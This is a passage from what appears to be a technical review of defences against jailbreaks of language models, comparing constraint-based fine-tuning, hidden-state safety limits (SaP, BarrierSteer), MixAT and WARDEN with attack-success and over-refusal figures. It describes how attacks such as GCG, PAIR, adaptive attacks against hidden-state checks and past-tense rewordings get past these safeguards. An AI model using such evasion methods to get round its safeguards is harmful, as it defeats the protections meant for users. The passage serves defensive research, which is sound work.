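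The fixed penalty did poorly, with 71% of answers judged harmless and a KL divergence of 1.9. The researchers list only one penalty weight for this task and applied it to both harmful and harmless prompts, so a better choice might have closed some of the gap. Finding a good penalty weight takes time. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where half of a network's weights had to be zero, finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method could meet the requirement in one. The pointwise method still needs some tuning because the developer has to choose the limits, and Hounie and colleagues tried four for the harmful prompts.

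### Evidence from related methods

Peng and colleagues provide independent evidence that limiting the harm of each answer works better than limiting average harm. They use reinforcement learning, in which other models score a model's answers for helpfulness and harm, and training makes answers with better scores more likely. If $C$ is the harm score, an average constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 0$. Peng and colleagues instead penalise $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$, which is zero only if no answer is unsafe. A very safe answer adds nothing to this average, so it cannot offset a harmful one. The penalty has a single weight for all prompts, and this weight never decreases during training.

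On Alpaca-7B, this method raised the share of answers scored as safe from 44.0% to 96.1%. Safe RLHF, which uses an average constraint, reached 90.6%. The new method also raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. The model that scored harm had also guided the training, which may have inflated both methods' safety rates. GPT-4, which had no part in the training, judged 72.0% of answers safe with the new method and 51.2% with Safe RLHF. On Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 judged 68.6% and 45.9% safe, respectively.

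Peng and colleagues gained a lot with a single weight, which supports the view that the important step is to count each violation separately. Their results don't show that every example needs its own multiplier.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues against individual limits, because enforcing safety on every sample would mean controlling the worst of all possible responses, which would make training "brittle". It instead penalises the average harm score, with a fixed weight, only when that average is above its limit. For example, if helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. In the paper's tests, people preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks.

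Pandit and colleagues' objection is reasonable when the limit covers everything a model might write, because training can sample only a few of the possible responses. It applies less to Hounie and colleagues, who limit the probability of one known refusal on each prompt and can compute that probability exactly in a single pass. This makes training easier, but the limit does little to control what the model writes when it doesn't refuse. Pandit and colleagues' own guarantee covers only the average, and in practice they use a moderate weight that they do not derive from the theorem.

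### Computing cost

Pointwise constraints on training prompts add almost nothing to the cost of fine-tuning. The model has to process each example anyway, and the same pass gives the violation. Updating the multiplier then takes one addition. In the re-ranking task, a pass through the training data took this long:

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Relevance only | 942 ± 3 |
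| Fixed penalty | 931 ± 30 |
| Average constraint | 939 ± 36 |
| Pointwise | 910 ± 175 |
| Relaxed pointwise | 888 ± 127 |

The reported times for the pointwise methods vary too much to rule out a small overhead, and Hounie and colleagues report no times for the safety task. But the times they do report show no overhead close to that of an inner search, even one that needs as little compute as CAT's.

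The multipliers also need little memory. There is one for each training example, so 12,000 of them stored at four bytes each take up 48 kilobytes. They can stay in ordinary memory, with only those for the current batch moving to the processor. All of the experiments ran on a quarter of one Nvidia B200, with 45 gigabytes of memory.

### Untested attacks and unseen prompts

The small amount of computation would be reason enough to choose pointwise constraints over a min-max objective if the resulting models were equally robust, but the experiments don't test that. The main comparison has no min-max baseline such as CAT or R2D2, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an optimised attack such as GCG or PAIR. The harmful test prompts are plain requests of the same three kinds as those in training. Optimised attacks could still often succeed against a model that refuses 99.8%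 of these prompts, since many models that refuse plain requests comply when an optimised suffix is added.

Earlier results give some reason to expect this. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss on unperturbed prompts, the success rate of GCG hardly changed. But their models already refused most plain requests, whereas the reference model of Hounie and colleagues refused none, which left much more for pointwise constraints to correct. Those constraints may have improved robustness somewhat, but nobody has measured the effect. All the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

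Hounie and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The models had been trained to produce standard refusals, so this test was easy to pass. They don't report how often the models refused harmless requests. The harmless training data contained ordinary instructions, not innocent questions that sound dangerous, so a model could have met both limits by learning to tell the style of BeaverTails from that of Alpaca, much as R2D2 learned to refuse commands.

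Meeting the limits in training doesn't guarantee meeting them on new prompts, even without an attacker. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues define successful learning under pointwise constraints as meeting the limit on all but a small fraction of new examples from the same distribution. They contrast this with robust optimisation, in which the developer specifies the set of possible changes in advance. A jailbreaker can choose prompts that the training distribution rarely produces.

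Hounie and colleagues encountered a failure of this kind when they first trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pointwise constraints changed the distribution of losses on the training prompts but barely changed it on the test prompts. They then built the cleaner BeaverTails set, on which they report their main results. In another experiment, on general preference data, the pointwise method ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one on 5% more of the training examples than a standard method did, but the two methods did equally well on the test examples.

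## Learned safety limits on a model's internal states

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that limits a model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute for each token, instead of its loss on each training prompt. SaP checks these limits while the model answers, so it covers every prompt, including those an attacker has optimised. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. SaP learns its limits from safe and unsafe answers, whereas Hounie and colleagues choose a refusal probability in advance.

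### Learning the limits

Training starts with a collection of answers labelled safe or unsafe. SaP records the hidden state $h$ at one layer as the model processes each answer. An encoder $g$ converts this state into a list of 16,384 features, $z = g(h)$, most of which are zero. SaP then fits $K$ linear limits:

$$v_k(z) = \varphi_k^\top z - \xi_k \le 0, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The vector $\varphi_k$ sets the direction of limit $k$ and the number $\xi_k$ sets its position. A state counts as safe if it meets every limit. The safe states form a polytope, a region with flat faces.

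Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, explain that training keeps safe states inside all the limits by a margin $m$ and pushes unsafe states past at least one limit by the same margin. Apart from regularisation terms, such a loss can be written as

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[m+v_k(z)\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}}\Big[m-\max_k v_k(z)\Big]_+.$$

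Suppose there are two limits, the margin is 0.5, and a state has $v_1=-1$ and $v_2=0.2$. If its label is "safe", the loss is 0.7, because the state exceeds the second limit. If its label is "unsafe", the loss is 0.3, because it exceeds that limit by less than the margin.

The maximum in this loss covers only the $K$ limits, so it is quick to compute. Training doesn't search for prompts or states that would get past the limits. It also sums the losses over all the collected states, so some unsafe states can remain inside the region.

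Chen and colleagues found that different limits came to detect different kinds of harm. Uehara and colleagues report trying between 1 and 60 limits on BeaverTails. The defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30 limits, and classification accuracy levelled off at about 30 to 40.

Uehara and colleagues needed fewer limits when they trained a separate set for each of the 14 harm categories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes each state as a list of features, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Two limits were enough for 12 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy on the instruction-tuned version ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. But they set the number of limits using a clustering score that requires at least two clusters, so the number could not have been lower than two. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the method was less accurate in nine categories than the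 best set of limits trained from random starting directions. These tests measured only classification and included no attacks.

### Moving a state back inside

When a state breaks a limit, SaP looks for a nearby state that meets all of them, and the model continues from there. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, reimplemented this step as

$$h^\star=\arg\min_{h'}\;\frac{\|h'-h\|_1}{d}+\omega\sum_k v_k(h')+\lambda\sum_k\big[v_k(h')\big]_+.$$

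Here $v_k(h')$ is the value of limit $k$ after encoding $h'$. The first term averages the changes to the state's $d$ coordinates. The middle term has a very small weight, $\omega=0.0001$, and the last term penalises broken limits with a fixed weight, $\lambda=2$. The encoder replaces negative features with zero, so the nearest permitted state has no simple formula. SaP therefore takes 100 gradient steps.

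A two-dimensional example, without the encoder or the middle term, has a single limit, $0.6h_1+0.8h_2\le1$. The state $(2,1)$ gives a value of 2, so it exceeds the limit by 1. The nearest permitted state by straight-line distance is $(1.4,0.2)$. SaP's formula measures distance differently, which makes $(2,-0.25)$ the nearest. Reaching it changes only the coordinate with the larger effect on the limit. Lowering that coordinate by one unit increases the distance term by 0.5 and reduces the penalty by $0.8\lambda$, so the state moves only if $\lambda$ is above 0.625.

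With steps of size 0.01, as in Tran and colleagues' implementation, the state comes within the limit after about 77 steps. It finishes near $(1.48,0.14)$, inside the limit but some distance from the formula's optimum. A state that started 1.5 beyond the limit would still exceed it by about 0.2 after 100 steps, so a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee that the corrected state meets the limit.

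BarrierSteer, the method that Tran and colleagues propose, replaces the search with a formula. It uses small neural networks $b_k$ as limits, with $b_k(h)\ge0$ for safe states, so the boundaries can curve. It then merges them into one smooth function:

$$B(h)=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

$B$ is never larger than the smallest $b_k$, so a state with $B(h)\ge0$ meets every limit. If the current state $h_t$ breaks a limit, BarrierSteer adjusts the movement from the previous token's state, $u_0=h_t-h_{t-1}$. With one merged limit, the smallest sufficient adjustment gives

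$$h'_t=h_t+\big[-\nabla B(h_t)^\top u_0-\alpha B(h_t)\big]_+\frac{\nabla B(h_t)}{\|\nabla B(h_t)\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, suppose the previous state was $(1,0.5)$, exactly on the limit, and $\alpha=0.1$. The state $(2,1)$ then moves to $(1.34,0.12)$, which gives a value of 0.9 and so lies just inside. If the previous state was already outside, the corrected one may be too. Tran and colleagues confirm that one correction does not guarantee a permitted state.

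### Computing cost

SaP fits its limits quickly but slows down every answer that needs correction. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tran and colleagues took 30 to 45 minutes to collect hidden states and another 3 to 6 minutes to fit the limits, generally using two H200 processors. A full CAPO run would take about 19 minutes on one A100, so SaP has no clear advantage in training time over worst-case training on embeddings. However, a developer can replace SaP's limits without retraining the model.

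The times for SaP also exclude producing attack prompts for the training data. At 20 minutes per prompt, running GCG on 320 harmful requests would take about 107 hours on one A100. A developer who already had such prompts could reuse them.

On Qwen2-1.5B, SaP added 191 milliseconds for each corrected token, compared with 2.4 for BarrierSteer. Reducing SaP's gradient steps from 100 to one only lowered its delay to 140 milliseconds, so most of the delay doesn't come from repeating the steps, and a better implementation might reduce it. Answering HarmBench's plain requests took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

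### Resistance to fixed attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on Llama 2 7B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2 1.5B. Tran and colleagues repeated the comparison under stricter conditions and added Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 320 HarmBench behaviours and tested on 80 others, while some earlier tests had included behaviours from the training data. SaP used 30 limits.

The baselines included Self-Reminder and Circuit Breaker, which trains a small set of added weights to redirect the hidden states behind harmful answers while preserving those behind ordinary ones. HarmBench's judge scored answers to nine kinds of attack, including GCG, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

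| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Circuit Breaker | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 9.1 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

SaP substantially reduced attack success on three models but not on Llama 2. GCG's success rate fell from 62.5% to 27.5% on Ministral and from 47.5% to 7.1% on Qwen2, but stayed at 22.5% on Llama 2. The attack success rate reported for SaP on Gemma may be slightly too low, since the nine separate rates in the paper's appendix average 10.0%, about the same as Circuit Breaker's.

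The training data in both studies already contained optimised attacks, so these results don't show that limits learned from ordinary data resist such attacks. Chen and colleagues learned their HarmBench limits from the model's responses to prompts from the three strongest attacks. Tran and colleagues trained on all nine attack methods, then tested the same methods on new harmful requests. Neither team ran an inner search that adapts to the defence as it develops, but both used attack prompts found by earlier searches.

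Tran and colleagues attribute BarrierSteer's advantage to its curved boundaries. They tested this on Qwen2 with harmful prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, training one limit for each of 14 categories. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 2.9% with linear limits and to 0.9% with curved ones. Linear limits can therefore work fairly well with BarrierSteer's correction, so SaP's weaker results may partly come from its own correction step.

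### Harmless requests and general ability

The next table gives results without a defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer, in that order. XSTest measures the share of 250 harmless prompts that a model refuses, so lower is better. GSM8K tests school-level mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.0 / 33.3 / 32.0 | 71.9 / 71.9 / 71.9 | 74.2 / 73.7 / 73.7 |
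| Ministral 8B | 20.4 / 15.6 / 21.0 | 64.7 / 64.5 / 63.1 | 64.2 / 64.7 / 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 / 38.7 / 43.4 | 46.5 / 46.6 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6 / 29.5 / 29.4 | 55.7 / 55.7 / 55.7 | 24.9 / 12.6 / 13.0 |

Both methods mostly preserve general ability and change over-refusal by about five percentage points or less. CAT did worse, lowering conversation scores on all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. Tran and colleagues report MT-Bench scores only for Gemma, which scored 7.19 without a defence, 7.16 with SaP and 7.15 with BarrierSteer.

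The exception is Qwen2's mathematics score, which fell by about half. Two simpler methods that shift hidden states in a fixed direction scored almost the same, and so did BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength. The drop may therefore come from how the researchers ran the test with these methods, not from the limits themselves.

Stronger corrections make the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising BarrierSteer's $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29.4% to 76.9% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%. The WildGuardMix experiment used $\alpha=1$, so some of its low rates of harmful responses may reflect a general loss of useful answers.

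### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attacker who can query the protected model can look for prompts that produce harmful answers while their hidden states stay inside the permitted region. Tran and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack that optimised its prompts while the correction was running. They used it only for evaluation, not for training. The success rates, in percent, were much higher than for the fixed attacks:

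| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Circuit Breaker | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 74.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0 | 2.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 62.0 | 40.0 | 49.3 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

SaP gave almost no protection. Attack success rates with SaP were all within four percentage points of those for the undefended model. The rounded percentages suggest that the test used 50 requests, so four points would be two requests. Chen and colleagues had found the same weakness on Qwen2, where an adaptive attack succeeded every time despite SaP.

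By contrast, the Phi-3 models trained with CAT and CAPO withstood a simple adaptive attack. SaP was tested on different models, so the comparison is indirect. A plausible reason for the difference is that SaP learns its limits once, from attacks made before the limits existed, while CAT and CAPO keep attacking the model as it changes.

BarrierSteer also learns its limits once, yet it greatly reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on three of the four models. Training can therefore provide some resistance to an attack the defender hasn't seen, even without an inner search. On Gemma, the attack still succeeded about half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

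BarrierSteer's advantage over SaP may be smaller than it appears in the table. Tran and colleagues write that their main comparison used $\alpha=0.01$, but the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match their runs at 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Ministral, 18.7% on Llama and 73.0% on Gemma. If they chose $\alpha$ for each model after seeing these results, the comparison favours BarrierSteer. For SaP, they varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ only on Gemma and only against fixed attacks.

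Even a perfect correction would guarantee only that a state lies inside the learned region. That region may include states that lead to harmful text, and the layers after the checked one can still change the outcome. SaP and BarrierSteer can check their limits on any prompt, unlike constraints on training prompts. However, anyone who runs an open model can switch off the correction, whereas protection from CAT or CAPO is part of the weights.

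Learned limits can also be used to block an answer without trying to repair it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes such a system, which Tran and colleagues cite as evidence that classifiers on hidden states can work in commercial products. In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It combines several techniques, so these figures don't isolate the hidden-state classifier's contribution.

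## Giving more weight to the hardest adversarial examples

CAT and CAPO search for a damaging perturbation of each harmful prompt and then average the losses, so a prompt that the attack breaks easily counts no more than one that the model always refuses. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues present WARDEN, which keeps the search and changes only the averaging, giving more weight to the prompts with the highest losses. WARDEN is an addition to an existing training method, and they tried it on CAT, CAPO and MixAT.

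### MixAT

CAT's perturbations stay close to the original wording of a prompt, which may explain why it often gives little protection against attacks that rephrase the request. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, in *MixAT* (2025), move the starting point of the search. Their perturbation set is

$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in \mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains rewordings of the harmful prompt $x$. A language model writes the rewordings using 40 persuasion strategies. For half of the training batches, MixAT picks a rewording at random and runs CAT's embedding search from there. For the other half, it starts from the plain prompt. The search is therefore a worst case over embedding shifts but not over rewordings.

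The table shows results for Zephyr 7B on 40 HarmBench prompts, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of prompts that at least one of seven attacks broke. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| CAT, retrained | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
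| Rewordings only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewordings and CAT in separate batches | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and CAT alone left it vulnerable to PAIR. Alternating between the two removed most of both weaknesses, and searching around the rewordings brought a further, smaller gain. The attacks also need to be updated as the model trains. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance on the original model, the any-attack rate roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3 8B.

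The protection makes models less useful. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the share of XSTest prompts answered from 98.0% to 40.0%. This share also varies with the random seed, ranging from 62.8% to 88.4% across three otherwise identical MixAT runs on Zephyr.

Training with MixAT took four hours on two A100 processors, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for CAT. MixAT was faster because it made 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training samples raised the training time on one H200 from about two hours to 16. CAT averaged 32 seconds per update, ten times as long as Xhonneux and colleagues measured for Mistral 7B, so training times from different studies are hard to compare.

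### The worst reweighting of the training set

Let $L_i$ be the loss on prompt $i$ after the attack, in a set of $n$ prompts. Ordinary averaging gives each prompt a weight of $1/n$. WARDEN instead uses the weights $q_i$ that make the weighted loss as high as possible, while limiting how far they can move from equal weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n q_iL_i(\theta)-\kappa D(q)\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log(nq_i)\le r.$$

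The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. $D(q)$, their KL divergence from equal weights, is zero when all the weights are equal and $\log n$ when a single prompt has all the weight. The developer chooses the limit $r$ and a small penalty $\kappa$ that keeps the calculation stable.

This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation because the model has to do well on every nearby distribution of the data. Here, those distributions are only different mixtures of the same training prompts, so a prompt outside the training set has zero weight in all of them.

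For a given model, the best weights have a formula:

1. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ for the limit on $D$. With $\tau=\lambda+\kappa$, the Lagrangian is $\lambda r+\sum_i q_iL_i-\tau D(q)$.
2. Hold $\tau$ fixed and add a second multiplier, $\mu$, for the requirement that the weights add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so $L_i-\tau(\log(nq_i)+1)-\mu=0$.
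3. Solving for $q_i$ shows that it is proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, and since the weights add up to 1,
$$q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$
*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) contains a similar proof.
4. Put these weights back into the Lagrangian. The individual losses cancel, which leaves $\lambda r+\tau\log\big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}\big)$.
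5. This expression is an upper bound on the worst weighted loss for every $\lambda$. The tightest bound gives WARDEN's training objective:
$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i(\theta)/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The bound equals the true maximum because the problem is concave in the weights $q$ and equal weights strictly satisfy the limit. Neural networks can introduce a duality gap through their parameters, but the parameters stay fixed in this calculation.

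The last part of the objective is a log-sum-exp. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) traces this use to Hu and Hong (2012). *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the same weights to spans of text in reinforcement learning.

The number $\tau$ acts as a temperature, which sets how strongly the weights favour high losses. For three prompts with losses of 1, 1 and 3, the results are:

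| Temperature | Weights | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.14 |
| Near zero | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 |

As the temperature falls, the log-sum-exp moves from the average loss to the largest one. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) uses this property to treat both as members of one family. At a temperature near zero, training minimizes the worst-case loss over prompts as well as over perturbations. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that putting all the weight on one example makes training unstable and usually hurts performance on the rest of the data.

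Sow and colleagues used the same weights on image classifiers. Standard adversarial training could reach 49% overall accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 but only 14% on the weakest class. Their method raised overall accuracy under attack by 3.5%, mostly through gains on vulnerable examples. Such gains need testing with varied attacks, because an older reweighting scheme for images lost its advantage when Hitaj, Masi and colleagues modified the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021).

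WARDEN adjusts the temperature $\lambda$ during training. The slope of its objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $r-D(q)$, so $\lambda$ should rise when the weights are too uneven and fall when they are more even than the limit requires. The WARDEN-L version learns $\lambda$ gradually along with the model, while WARDEN-O solves for the best $\lambda$ on every batch.

With $r=0.1$, a typical setting, the best temperature for the three losses above is about 2.2, and the weights are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.55. In a batch of 64, the same limit caps a single prompt at about 10% of the weight, six times its equal share. If all the losses shrink to a tenth, the best temperature does too, and the weights stay the same, provided $\kappa$ is small enough. With the temperature fixed at 1, the same reduction would change the weights from 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79 to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38.

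### Relative losses and fixed limits

The per-example multipliers of Hounie and colleagues also give hard examples more weight, but they depend on how far a loss exceeds a fixed limit, while WARDEN's weights depend on how a loss compares with the others in the batch. The table uses a temperature of 1 and a limit of 2.25.

| Losses | WARDEN's weights | Amounts over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 0, 0, 0 |
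| 1, 1, 3 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 5, 5, 7 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.75, 2.75, 4.75 |

Adding the same number to every loss leaves WARDEN's weights unchanged. In the first row, a constrained method would have no violations to correct, so its multipliers would shrink and training could concentrate on usefulness. WARDEN would still give extra weight to the third prompt. In the last row, every multiplier would grow, but WARDEN's weights would still sum to 1. Hounie and colleagues similarly note that distributionally robust methods usually optimise a single objective and impose no constraints.

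A multiplier also persists from one batch to the next, whereas WARDEN recalculates its weights from the prompts in each batch. Suppose one batch has losses of 1, 1 and 3 and another has 5, 5 and 7. The prompt with a loss of 3 gets a weight of 0.79, and those with a loss of 5 get 0.11 each, although the attack does more damage to them. If all six prompts were in one batch, the prompt with a loss of 3 would get about 0.01 and those with a loss of 5 about 0.10 each.

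With CAPO, a high loss can mean either that a prompt is vulnerable or that the model has overshot CAPO's target. If the target is 2, refusal preferences of −1 and 5 both give a loss of 9, so WARDEN weights them equally. In the second case, the extra weight makes the model less inclined to refuse a prompt it already refuses firmly.

### Effects on robustness and harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues kept each base method's search procedure, perturbation limit, data and optimiser. A difference in robustness should therefore come from the weighting, although the perturbations the search finds will differ as the models diverge. The comparison is less controlled for MixAT, because the baseline is a released model that they did not train.

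They tested the models on 40 HarmBench prompts, using plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives the average attack success rate over these four tests and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, both in percent.

| Model and base method | ASR: base | ASR: WARDEN-L | ASR: WARDEN-O | Harmless: base | Harmless: WARDEN-L | Harmless: WARDEN-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
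| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.50 | 3.88 | 6.25 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 19.75 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1.25 | 0.00 | – | 97.5 | 100.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.00 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 38.63 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.63 | 7.75 | 6.50 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
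| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.25 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.13 | 1.25 | – | 90.0 | 100.0 | – |

WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate in 14 of 16 comparisons. The other two were on Llama 2 with CAPO, where no attack had succeeded even without WARDEN. The largest improvement was on Mistral with CAPO, where WARDEN-O reduced the success rate of every kind of attack. The rate fell from 67.5% to 32.5% for plain harmful requests and from 55.0% to 27.5% for GCG. The model answered one fewer of the 40 harmless requests, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly. This is the best evidence that unequal weights can improve robustness without changing the attack used in training or generally increasing refusals.

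On Zephyr with CAPO, WARDEN-O roughly halved the attack success rate, but the model also stopped answering half of the harmless requests. Some of the apparent robustness may be a tendency to refuse. Similarly, on Llama 3 with CAT, WARDEN-L stopped every attack, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests. WARDEN-O avoided that loss, but it lowered the attack success rate only from 6.25% to 4.50%. Zhang and colleagues call the Llama 3 result the main exception to their finding that WARDEN preserves usefulness, though the drop on Zephyr was larger.

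On Zephyr and Mistral, the choice of base method mattered more than the weighting. Ordinary CAT had a lower attack success rate than CAPO with WARDEN-O on both models and answered more harmless requests. WARDEN helped CAPO most because CAPO alone left these models so vulnerable.

The gains over CAT are smaller and less certain. On Mistral, most of the improvement was against GCG, which broke seven of the 40 prompts instead of 13. Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT for these comparisons, and the retrained versions were weaker than the released ones on Zephyr and Llama 3. The released CAT models had attack success rates of 5.00% on Zephyr and 1.25% on Llama 3, both lower than WARDEN-O's, although the released Llama 3 model answered only 85% of harmless requests.

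MixAT's fall from 1.25% to zero on Zephyr is about one prompt in 40 on each of two tests. Differences in testing can change the results by much more. Zhang and colleagues found that GCG never succeeded against the released MixAT model, whereas Dékány and colleagues found that it succeeded 12.5% to 17.5% of the time against MixAT on Zephyr.

The averages also leave out the attacks that CAT handles worst. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, PAIR and TAP, which rewrite prompts automatically, each broke the released Zephyr CAT model on 42.5% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues included neither, so their results don't show whether reweighting helps against this kind of attack. They acknowledge that emphasising hard examples from one kind of attack does not guarantee protection against a very different one.

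### Choosing the temperature

To test how much the temperature $\lambda$ matters, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral with CAPO in three ways. The average attack success rate was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when the model learned $\lambda$ starting from 5, and 20.6% when WARDEN-O recalculated it for each batch. The recalculated value fell quickly during training, so the hardest prompts got much more weight than they would have at a temperature near 5.

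These results favour recalculating the temperature, but they also suggest that separate training runs can differ considerably. With a temperature near 5, losses of 1, 1 and 3 get weights of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, which is fairly close to ordinary averaging. Yet the fixed version did worse than plain CAPO (53.6% against 44.1%). The learned version used a learning rate of only 0.001 for $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ would probably have stayed near 5 over several hundred updates. If so, the fixed and learned versions used similar weights, and much of the 17-point gap between them may be chance. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would settle this, so the size of WARDEN-O's advantage is also uncertain.

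Putting too much weight on hard prompts also made attacks more successful. As the limit $r$ increased, the attack success rate on Mistral fell until $r$ was about 0.1 and then rose again, while usefulness changed little. The best $r$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, depending on the model and base method. Zhang and colleagues tuned $r$ for each combination on validation data separate from the test prompts. They kept the base methods' existing settings, which may have given WARDEN a small advantage.

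### Computing cost

Zhang and colleagues say that WARDEN uses a comparable amount of compute to its base methods, but they give no training times. The claim is plausible because reweighting needs no extra passes through the model. Training already produces a loss for each prompt, so WARDEN only has to take exponentials of these losses and, in WARDEN-O, search for the best value of one variable. For a batch of 64, that takes a few thousand arithmetic operations, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion to process one token. WARDEN also has no multipliers to store. However, it still needs the base method's inner search, so it is slower than putting constraints on unperturbed training prompts.

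## Whether measured robustness holds for new prompts and stronger attacks

WARDEN can only shift weight among the prompts in its training set, and R2D2, CAT and CAPO also start from a fixed list of harmful requests. An attacker can use wording that isn't on the list, and a simple change can be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. With 20 rewordings per request, they broke R2D2 on 98% of the requests, compared with 23% for the direct versions. The future tense worked almost as well, at 94%.

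The size of the effect depends on the judge. The figures above are from GPT-4, but with Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rise was from 21% to 56%. Some of the increase may also come from allowing 20 attempts. But on GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the direct request, so the change of tense clearly matters.

### Poor search and poor coverage

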